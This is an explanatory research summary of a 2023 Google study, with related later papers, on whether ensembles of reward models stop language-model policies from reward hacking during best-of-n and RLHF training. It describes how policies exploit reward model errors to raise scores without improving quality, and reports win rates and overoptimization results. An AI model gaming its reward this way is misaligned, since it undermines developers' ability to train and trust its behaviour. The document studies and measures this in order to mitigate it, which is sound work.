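# Eisenstein et al. (2023) on reward model ensembles and the errors their members share

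## What the study asked and how it was set up

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and predicts, as a numerical score, how much people would like the response. AI developers improve the language models behind chatbots and summarizers by training them to write responses that score higher. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. The score is only a stand-in for human judgment, so a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. When a policy gets high scores because the reward model is wrong, this is called *reward hacking*.

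A long-established way to deal with unreliable predictors in machine learning is to train several and combine their outputs into one, in the hope that their mistakes partly cancel. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, released in December 2023, tests whether scoring a policy's responses with five reward models instead of one prevents the policy from exploiting reward model errors. It found that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The paper's twelve authors, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, are Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal, Alekh Agarwal, Ahmad Beirami, Alexander D'Amour, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Adam Fisch, Katherine Heller, Stephen Pfohl, Deepak Ramachandran, Peter Shaw and Jonathan Berant. They revised it in August 2024 and presented it that year as a poster at the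 first Conference on Language Modeling.

Ten of the paper's twelve authors had already presented part of the work at a workshop on distribution shift at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. That shorter paper, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023), was mostly about how much reward models disagree, and its abstract ended with the hopeful finding that a simple ensemble can help. The full paper kept that finding and added the cases where an ensemble does not help.

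### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one on a scale, so the usual training data are comparisons: a prompt *x*, a response that a human rater preferred, and one that the rater rejected. To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, then

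P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater picks the first response, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

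The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted probability, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. This hardly matters with a single reward model, but it does for some ensembles. If the combined score is the lowest of five members' scores, and one member scores everything 10 points below the rest, that member alone determines every combined score. The Google team therefore added a small penalty during training, with a weight of 0.01, on the square of the sum of the two responses' scores, which pulls all the reward models toward a common zero.

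### Two ways to optimize against a score

The simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*: draw *n* responses from the policy, score them all, and keep the top one. The policy itself does not change. The other way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does change the policy, by training it to maximize

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀, so a large λ keeps the policy close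 to its starting point, while a small λ lets it move further to reach a higher score.

Best-of-*n* also moves the distribution of outputs, and there is a neat formula for how far. Rank all the responses the policy might give to a prompt by score, and let *u* be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of *n* draws lands at position *u* with density *n·u*^(*n*−1), so selection multiplies the probability of a response there by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, log *n* + (*n* − 1)·E[log *u*], and for the best of *n* draws the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. The result is

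KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is exact when no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise. For *n* = 64, the largest value in the study, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, which leaves about 3.2 nats. For *n* = 2 the figure is only 0.19.

The derivation also shows why best-of-*n* is the milder method. Best-of-*n* can make a response at most *n* times as likely as before, while RLHF has no such limit. In theory, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), then rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. If two equally good responses start out equally likely and the reward model overrates one by half a point, then with λ at 0.1 the overrated response ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training runs move toward this optimum but stop well short of it. Even so, RLHF moved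 the policy much further than best-of-*n* did in the Google team's experiments.

This movement makes the reward model's errors so harmful. Developers check a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which come from the same pool of responses as the training data. A reward model can do well on them and still give odd scores to text that is rare in that pool. Optimization selects for high scores, and a score is high either because the response is good or because the error is large and positive. The harder the selection, the more of the winning responses win because of error, and the less they resemble anything a human rater compared. Eisenstein and colleagues described even best-of-*n* as "semi-adversarial" because it promotes outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

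### Underspecification and an earlier negative result

The Google team attributes disagreement between reward models trained on the same comparisons to *underspecification*. Training data underspecify a model when many settings of its parameters fit the data equally well. These settings perform alike on familiar inputs, so no test on held-out data can tell them apart, but they can give quite different outputs on unfamiliar ones. Which setting a developer ends up with depends on accidents such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. D'Amour, Heller and Eisenstein had helped write a long 2022 paper on underspecification across machine learning, and the new study applied the idea to reward models.

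Underspecification is a problem for anyone who relies on one reward model, but it can help an ensemble. When members score unfamiliar text differently, combining their scores can reduce individual errors, or the disagreement can at least be used as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. This requires the members to differ where they are wrong, and the best earlier evidence suggested that they do not differ enough.

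Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had built ensembles by copying a single pretrained language model, giving each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and training each copy on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They first tried to use disagreement among the copies to reduce the number of labels needed. From each batch of 16 random comparisons, they chose the one on which the copies disagreed most and revealed only its human label, up to 4,096 labels in all. Reward models trained this way were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

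That failure could have had several causes, so they looked at the disagreement directly. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them compute an ensemble's error on every comparison. If disagreement is a good warning sign, it should be large where the error is large. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and rose to 0.36, the best they found, for an ensemble of 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. The ensembles' pooled probabilities matched the human choices fairly well, but their disagreement gave little indication of which predictions were wrong.

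Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared starting point was the problem. Finetuning is the further training of a general language model on a specific task. It needs little data because the model stays close to what it learned in *pretraining*, the long first stage on general text, so copies finetuned from one pretrained model also stay close to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models separately, but they could not test this because they had only one pretrained model at each size. Their ensembles may also have been too small. The correlation rose with the size of the ensemble, and they thought that thousands of members might be enough even with a shared starting point. They had also studied only summarization.

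By late 2023, Coste and three co-authors had circulated a much more optimistic result. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, 2024) reported that optimizing against a cautious combination of the members' scores "practically eliminates" overoptimization in best-of-*n*. In those experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human raters.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

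To test the suspicion about shared pretraining, the Google team pretrained T5, a family of language models that Google introduced in 2019, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed. The team then finetuned each pretrained model five times on the task data, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, or 225 in all. The team released all 15 pretrained models, which were, as far as they knew, the first public set of repeated T5 pretraining runs.

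The 25 reward models can be arranged in a grid in which each row holds the five finetuned from one pretrained model. A *finetune ensemble* is a row. Its five members share their pretraining and differ only in the finetuning seed, much like the ensembles that Gleave and Irving built. A *pretrain ensemble* takes one reward model from each row. Both kinds have five members of the same size, trained on the same task data, so if the pretrain ensemble does better, the separate pretraining is the likely reason. The individual reward models can also be compared in pairs. Of the 300 possible pairs, 50 share a pretrained model and 250 do not, and the pairs that share one agree much more.

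The pretraining seed set the random initial weights of each of the five pretrained models. It also determined which sample of the pretraining corpus each model was trained on, because no run got through the whole corpus even once. The grid therefore cannot show whether a benefit from separate pretraining comes from the weights, the text or both. This matters little in practice, since anyone who pretrains several models gets both kinds of variation. All 25 reward models share the architecture, the source of the pretraining text and the task data, and an error that comes from any of these can turn up in every member of either kind of ensemble.

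### Tasks, policies and judges

The team ran the experiment on three tasks. In the first, TL;DR, the policy summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one example, a runner who had a baby a year earlier describes her pelvic pain in a long post, and the policy has to summarize it in a couple of sentences. The reward models learned from human comparisons between such summaries. In the second task, Helpfulness, the policy writes the next reply in a conversation between a person and a digital assistant. The reward models for this task learned from human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published in 2022.

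In the third task, the policy writes one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from the XSum dataset, and the only aim is factual accuracy. The reward models were trained on natural language inference data, in which people had labeled whether one passage follows from another, rather than on comparisons of summaries. The score reflects the probability that the summary follows from the article, so a summary that leaves out every detail can score very well.

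The policy for the two summarization tasks was the public 770-million-parameter T5. Conversation demands more background knowledge, so for Helpfulness the team used a small version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023. They first finetuned each policy on example responses, and they measured KL divergence from this finetuned version, π₀. Best-of-*n* used up to 64 responses on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness. For RLHF, they repeated the training at five to seven values of λ per task, from 0.01 up to 0.3 or 0.5, for 20,000 steps each time, to see how quality changed as the policy moved further from π₀. All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the study measured only systems of that size.

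To check whether a higher score meant a better response, the team needed a judge other than the reward models they were optimizing against. *Overoptimization*, the measurable form of reward hacking, shows up when the optimized score keeps rising while the judge's rating stalls or falls. The team used two language models as judges. One was a larger reward model built on T5-XXL, which has about 11 billion parameters. It was trained on the same task data as the smaller reward models, so it may repeat some of their mistakes. The other was a large PaLM 2 model, prompted to pick the better of two responses and not trained on the task's comparisons. Because it was expensive to run, the team used it only on policies optimized against the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

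## How reward models trained on the same data come to disagree

The 25 reward models for each task and size look nearly interchangeable on comparisons held back from training. At 3 billion parameters, they give the higher score to the summary that the human rater preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25. On assistant dialogue, the average is 69.2% and the standard deviation is 0.6 points. The standard deviation never exceeds 1.2 points in the study. Model size affects accuracy much more than the seed does. Going from 220 million to 3 billion parameters adds 5.6 points on summaries.

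Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two reward models agree. If each gets 28.6% of comparisons wrong, they might fail on the same ones and never disagree, or fail on entirely different ones and disagree about 57% of all comparisons. A better test is to compare the scores they give to the same text, which Eisenstein and colleagues did with text written by the policies.

### One reward model picks and the others score

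In the best-of-*n* version of the test, one reward model selects the best of *n* summaries of a Reddit post. The other 24 reward models of the same size then score the selected summary. Four of them share the first model's pretraining, and 20 do not.

With *n* = 1 there is nothing to pick, so the average score is the same for all three groups, 0.673 for the 3-billion-parameter models. At *n* = 64 the picker gives its own choice an average score of 2.881, while reward models from the same pretraining give it 2.631 and those from other pretrainings give it 2.349. These scores are 2.208, 1.958 and 1.676 higher than at *n* = 1. The other models' gain is therefore about 89% of the picker's apparent gain if they share its pretraining and about 76% if they don't.

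Some of the gain is bound to disappear when responses are selected with one imperfect measure and checked with another. If two reward models' scores for responses to the same prompt have equal spread, a correlation of ρ, and a roughly linear relationship, a response that scores *d* points above average on the first model will score, on average, ρ·*d* points above average on the second. The confirmed share of the gain is therefore ρ for any *n*. The 3-billion-parameter results fit this well. The share confirmed by reward models from other pretrainings is 76% at both *n* = 2 and *n* = 64, and the gap in points grows from 0.150 to 0.532 only because the gain itself grows. At this size, most of the disagreement in best-of-*n* therefore seems to be present already in ordinary samples from the policy.

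The gap remains with larger reward models. The table gives the share of the picker's gain that also appears in the other models' scores at the largest *n* on each task.

| Task | Reward model size | Same pretraining | Other pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (*n* = 64) | 220 million | 94% | 80% |
| | 770 million | 92% | 74% |
| | 3 billion | 89% | 76% |
| Assistant dialogue (*n* = 32) | 220 million | 92% | 78% |
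| | 770 million | 90% | 79% |
| | 3 billion | 89% | 81% |

The values in the same-pretraining column fall with model size on both tasks, so the finetuning seed matters more in the larger models. On dialogue, the gap between the two columns shrinks from 14 points to 8. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but separate pretraining might make less difference in a much bigger model.

Scores can differ without changing which response wins, so Eisenstein et al. also measured how often two reward models choose the same response. Given 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds choose the same one 40.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for two that share a pretraining seed and 6.25% for random choice. Agreement is well above chance, but changing the pretraining seed still changes the winning summary more often than not. Even with only two summaries, models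 with different pretraining seeds disagree 22% of the time. Many of these switches may be harmless, since several samples from one policy can be about equally good. The cross-scoring results are a better guide to how much a switch matters.

### Disagreement during RLHF

RLHF moves the policy much further than best-of-*n*, and under RLHF the disagreement does get worse. Every 2,000 training steps on the Reddit task, the team drew five summaries of each validation post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones). The average correlation fell during training, most sharply at low values of λ, where the penalty is weakest. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

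Part of the fall in agreement could be because RLHF makes a policy's outputs more alike. Even two good reward models would then agree less on how to rank five summaries of the same post. That alone would not explain why the pretraining seed makes such a difference.

The paper's abstract describes overoptimization as a situation in which optimizing against one reward model "does not improve reward" according to a second one trained on the same comparisons. This is too strong as a general description of the results. In best-of-*n*, scores from the other reward models do improve by a large amount, though by less than the score from the model used to pick the responses suggests.

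The strong wording holds for some of the RLHF runs. The table shows the average score after RLHF on Reddit summaries with a single reward model. The scores come from the T5-XXL evaluator, which is itself a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

| λ | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.966 | −0.791 | −0.736 |
| 0.3 | −0.783 | −0.387 | −0.299 |
| 0.1 | −0.397 | 0.758 | 0.787 |
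| 0.03 | −0.458 | 1.511 | 1.590 |
| 0.01 | −1.784 | 1.429 | 1.728 |

With a 220-million-parameter reward model, weakening the penalty first raises the evaluator's score on summaries and then lowers it sharply. The policy trained at λ = 0.01 scores 0.8 points lower than the one trained at λ = 0.5, the strongest penalty. Dialogue shows the same pattern, with the score peaking at 1.432 at λ = 0.1 and dropping to −0.349 at λ = 0.025. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the score on summaries rises each time the penalty is weakened, and the score on dialogue dips only slightly at the end, from 2.321 to 2.245. The abstract's claim is therefore fair for small reward models under weak penalties. For the largest ones, optimizing against one reward model improves this evaluator's score almost throughout, though the evaluator may share some of their errors.

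### From a new seed to a new model family

Changes much smaller than a new pretraining seed can also make scores differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained one reward model from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. They added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the model and continued training all ten layers on the same data. The ten reward models differ in only 20,480 parameters. On the preferred responses in RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the variance among the ten scores averaged more than 4, or a typical spread of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%.

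Harmless offsets between the models' scores could produce such a spread. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also looked at the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which cancels the offsets, and still found substantial variance. Much of this disagreement may come from where each layer started and how soon training stopped. The training loss for a single linear layer on frozen inputs has no local minima where training could get stuck, so longer training should make the ten layers more alike. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system that uses disagreement to choose which responses to compare, also trains several small output networks on one frozen language model. To prevent a similar collapse, it adds a penalty that keeps each network near its own random starting point.

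Replacing the base model is a much bigger change than using a new pretraining seed. The open model families Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) differ in architecture, pretraining text and the later training that turns them into assistants.

The choice of base model has a large effect on accuracy. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same preference data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They sorted the models into three groups by size and compared the best in each group with the group's Llama 3 model, the most common choice at the time. The best alternative scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench. Nearly all the models did well on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, so the differences came from the harder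 categories. The training set was small, and Ahrabian and colleagues caution that some models might behave differently with more data. Still, even allowing for the different test sets, changing the base model affected accuracy much more than changing the seed did in the Google study.

The base model's later training matters as well as its pretraining. When Ahrabian and colleagues built a reward model on a Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, it scored 72.9 on RewardBench, compared with 84.2 for one built on a version that had also been trained on example responses.

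In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to that test set, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of base model can matter more than a tenfold difference in size. On mathematics, their reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with RLHF. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of from Tulu, even if it had a high benchmark score and although both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. As with the T5 models, test accuracy was a better guide to behavior under mild selection than under RLHF. In best-of-16, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results across 113 reward models.

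A difference in accuracy may just mean that one base model is better suited to the task. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also found differences in values. They had ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked for the worst thing instead. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure the broad concerns of agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship).

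For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.40 to 0.43), which is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect.

Those ten reward models also differed in their developers and training data. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. When they repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the difference between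 Llama and Gemma weakened only at roughly 100,000. A Qwen-based reward model leaned even further toward communion than the Gemma-based one, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

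The leanings are present before any preference training. In theory, RLHF multiplies each response's probability by e^(*r*/λ) and rescales. Running this backwards, the reward that would turn a language model π₁ into another model π₂ is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ · log(π₂(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Any two language models therefore define a reward function between them. Christian and colleagues calculated a version of it for every word the models shared, giving little weight to words neither was likely to produce. For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" question was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried, with sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The raw pretrained versions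 of the two smaller models showed the same split between agency and communion.

These results support the Google team's view that pretraining has a lasting effect on reward models, but they cannot confirm how large the effect of a pretraining seed is. Llama and Gemma differ in the same direction across versions and sizes, while there is no reason to expect different seeds to shift a model's scores in one consistent direction. Five Llama-based reward models with different pretraining seeds could disagree about many individual responses and still all favor "Freedom". It is less certain how much such preferences affect the scores of whole paragraphs, because nearly all of the evidence comes from one-word answers.

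## What combining five reward models improves

If reward models trained on the same comparisons make partly different mistakes, combining five of them should leave a policy with fewer mistakes to exploit. The scores must be on a common scale before they can be combined, and ordinary training does not put them on one.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. Suppose reward models A and B score three responses to one prompt. A gives them 3, 2 and 0, while B gives them 0, 2 and 3. The lower scores are 0, 2 and 0, so taking the minimum selects the second response, which both models score fairly high. Adding 10 to all of A's scores makes B's score the lower one for every response, so the minimum selects the third response,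 which A scores lowest. If the 10 is added to B's scores instead, the minimum selects the first response.

The mean does not have this problem because it rises by 5 for all three responses, so the second still scores highest. The median has the same problem in larger ensembles, because one member's constant may put its scores in the middle for every response to a prompt.

The small penalty that the Google team added during training takes away this freedom. With *y*⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and *y*⁻ for the other, the loss to minimize for each comparison is

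−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)) + 0.01 · (*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))².

The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign beside a log-likelihood to be maximized, which would push the sum of the two scores away from zero; the plus sign would be right in a loss. Adding a constant *C* to both scores leaves the first term unchanged and adds 2*C* to the sum inside the second. The penalty is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, as 1 and −1 do, so it favors one constant for each prompt. The reward models for factual summaries didn't need this penalty because they learned from labels on single examples, which already fix the level of the scores.

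The penalty is also useful without an ensemble. *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, describes it as a way to make a single reward model's scores average zero. The option is off by default, with a recommended weight of 0.01, and Hugging Face credits the Google paper for it.

### Four ways to combine five scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules for combining the five scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The rules give different results when a bad response fools one member. If four members give it 0 and the fifth gives it 5, the mean is 1, the median and the minimum are both 0, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1. A policy has to fool three of the five members to raise the median and all five to raise the minimum.

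The rules performed surprisingly alike, given how different they are. The team's main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts for which the judge prefers the optimized response to an ordinary one from the starting policy. In best-of-*n*, changing the rule never moved the win rate by more than 2.4 percentage points on Reddit summaries or dialogue, and the plain mean usually had the highest win rate or came close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with the smaller reward models.

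Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, got a similar result on school mathematics problems with known answers, so no model had to act as judge. They drew 32 answers to each of 120 problems from a small language model and used five reward models from three families to choose among them. Averaging the five scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems. No other method of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, was clearly better. An ensemble of five beat a single member by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find, and the test could easily have missed modest differences between the methods.

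### Results with best-of-*n*

The table shows the Google team's win rates with the mean, according to the T5-XXL evaluator.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (*n* = 64) | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant dialogue (*n* = 32) | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
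| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

In every row, the pretrain ensemble scores highest, followed by the finetune ensemble and then the single model. On summaries, more than half of the pretrain ensemble's advantage over a single model comes from separate pretraining. On dialogue with the largest models, most of it comes from averaging five models, whether or not they were pretrained separately. The finetune ensemble gains 2.6 points over a single model, and separate pretraining adds only 1.1 more. The choice of combining rule can make a larger difference than separate pretraining does. At this size, a finetune ensemble that uses the mean beats a pretrain ensemble that uses any of the other three rules, the best of which reaches 79.8%.

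An ensemble should also be compared with a larger single model. Five 770-million-parameter reward models have 3.85 billion parameters in total. As a pretrain ensemble, they do about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and 1.3 points better on dialogue, which is a small gain for the cost of five pretraining runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the same comparison for ordinary language models, which predict text instead of scoring it. Most ensembles predicted text less well than a single model of the same total size, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

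### Results with RLHF

RLHF is the harder test. The next table shows the T5-XXL evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries at the two weakest KL penalties, where the ensemble again uses the mean of its reward models' scores.

| Reward model size | λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.458 | −0.456 | −0.343 |
| | 0.01 | −1.784 | −1.310 | −0.817 |
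| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.511 | 1.659 | 1.852 |
| | 0.01 | 1.429 | 1.562 | 2.037 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.590 | 2.088 | 1.997 |
| | 0.01 | 1.728 | 2.356 | 2.366 |

The 770-million-parameter models provide the strongest evidence for separate pretraining. Lowering λ from 0.03 to 0.01 gives the policy more freedom to optimize for a high score. With a single reward model, the evaluator's score then falls from 1.511 to 1.429. It also falls with a finetune ensemble, from 1.659 to 1.562, but rises with a pretrain ensemble, from 1.852 to 2.037. The score also rises for pretrain ensembles under the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The fall for finetune ensembles is less consistent, since their score rises slightly under the mean minus the standard deviation, from 1.533 to 1.579.

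With 220-million-parameter models, even pretrain ensembles overoptimize. Their score on summaries drops by about half a point at the last step, compared with 1.3 points for single models. On dialogue, as λ goes from 0.05 to 0.025, the pretrain ensemble's score falls from 1.750 to 1.220, while the finetune ensemble's falls from 1.503 to 0.041. Separate pretraining prevents most of the decline here. Subtracting the standard deviation, a more cautious rule, makes the pretrain ensemble's fall on dialogue steeper.

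At 3 billion parameters, any ensemble is much better than a single model, but on summaries the two kinds of ensemble are hard to tell apart. With the mean, they finish at 2.366 and 2.356, and the finetune ensemble is slightly ahead at λ = 0.03 and 0.1. With the median, the pretrain ensemble leads 2.431 to 2.206 at λ = 0.01. On dialogue, it leads under all three rules at the same λ.

Comparisons at equal λ can be misleading, because policies trained with the same λ can end up at different KL divergences. Averaging members that disagree makes scores less spread out, and smaller score differences have the same effect in the RLHF objective as a larger λ. A pretrain ensemble, whose members disagree more, may therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point. The team's plots of score against KL divergence, which use the median, account for this and show that pretrain ensembles consistently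 outperform finetune ensembles.

Ensembles of both kinds brought only small gains on the factual summaries of news articles. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model for this task favors the same simple strategy of writing very little. If so, adding a model trained with another seed does little to help.

### How far to trust the judges

The figures in both tables depend on T5-XXL, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it evaluates. It agrees with the human rater on 71.5% of held-out comparisons for dialogue, only 2.3 points more than the 3-billion-parameter models, and on 79.5% for summaries, 8.1 points more.

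This overlap could make ensembling look more beneficial than it is. Averaging removes some of the quirks that come from individual seeds but keeps what all the models learned from the task data. T5-XXL was also trained on that data, so the average of five scores may move closer to T5-XXL's score without moving equally far toward human judgments.

The PaLM 2 judge, which had no access to the comparisons, is a better check. The team gave it each pair of responses in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and took a majority vote over eight samples per order. Its ratings confirmed that single 3-billion-parameter reward models do significantly worse than ensembles in best-of-*n* on both tasks. They also confirmed the advantage of pretrain over finetune ensembles on summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds on dialogue.

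When PaLM 2 was used to evaluate the RLHF policies, pretrain ensembles still reached equal or higher win rates at lower KL divergence. But the PaLM 2 evaluations also showed more reward hacking than the T5-XXL scores did. The PaLM 2 win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point, while the T5-XXL scores for the 3-billion-parameter runs hardly fell. The evidence that ensembles beat single reward models is therefore fairly strong, but the T5-XXL scores probably make the policies look better than they are. The team used no human raters, so it is unknown how much of either result people would notice.

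### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Coste and three co-authors reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-*n*. They did not need to check how well a judge matches people, because they treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labeled the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models (7 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and scored the final responses. To imitate disagreement between human raters, the team flipped 25% of the labels at random in half of the experiments. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, so every ensemble was a finetune ensemble.

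The team ran best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The gold score did not decline when they used the minimum of the members' scores or subtracted a multiple of the members' variance from the mean. Using the plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also took a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

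Several features of this design favor ensembles. Human raters can share a consistent wrong preference, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, but random flips don't introduce one. The compared responses also came from the policy's own starting version, so the reward models had trained on the kind of text they would first have to score. In the Google study, the dialogue comparisons came from a different and much larger language model. The gold model's own mistakes also go undetected. If it overrates a certain kind of response, the smaller models learn to do so too, and the result counts as an improvement.

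The two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that a KL penalty also helps. The Google team's clear cases of overoptimization came from RLHF, where Coste's team also needed the penalty. The studies differ more on averaging the members' scores, which was the weakest way to combine them in one study and as good as any in the other. Noisy labels may partly explain the difference. The number of responses may also matter, because a single member that scores a bad response much too high has far more chances to determine the choice among 12,500 responses than among 64.

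### Cheaper ensembles and the value of separate pretraining

Five complete reward models need five times the memory and computation of one, so most later work has looked for ways to use less. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. When a larger gold model judged the results of RLHF, this worked about as well as three separate reward models.

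Another method gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays frozen. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a related technique, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Another option is to average the parameters of several reward models into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any single member.

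Banerjee and colleagues did not change the average score of their ten output layers, but used the disagreement among the layers to adjust the KL penalty. Their method penalizes the policy more for making a response likelier when the ten scores for that response vary widely. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty. Quality, as scored by a separate reward model, varied less from run to run with the adjusted penalty. Less variation makes a bad run less likely, but does not by itself improve the average run.

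All of these methods start from one pretrained model, so they give up the differences that made pretrain ensembles stronger. The language-model experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest how much that might cost. They trained small models together for part of a run, then let copies continue separately with the remaining data in different orders. As a measure of useful diversity, they took the amount by which pooling the copies' predictions lowered the average prediction loss. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of this benefit that disappeared was approximately

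0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Sharing half of the training loses about 63% of the benefit, and sharing 90% loses about 82%. LoRA copies kept only a quarter to a half of the benefit that fully trained copies from the same starting point kept. These percentages may not carry over to reward models, which are trained on a new task after the split instead of continuing with the old one.

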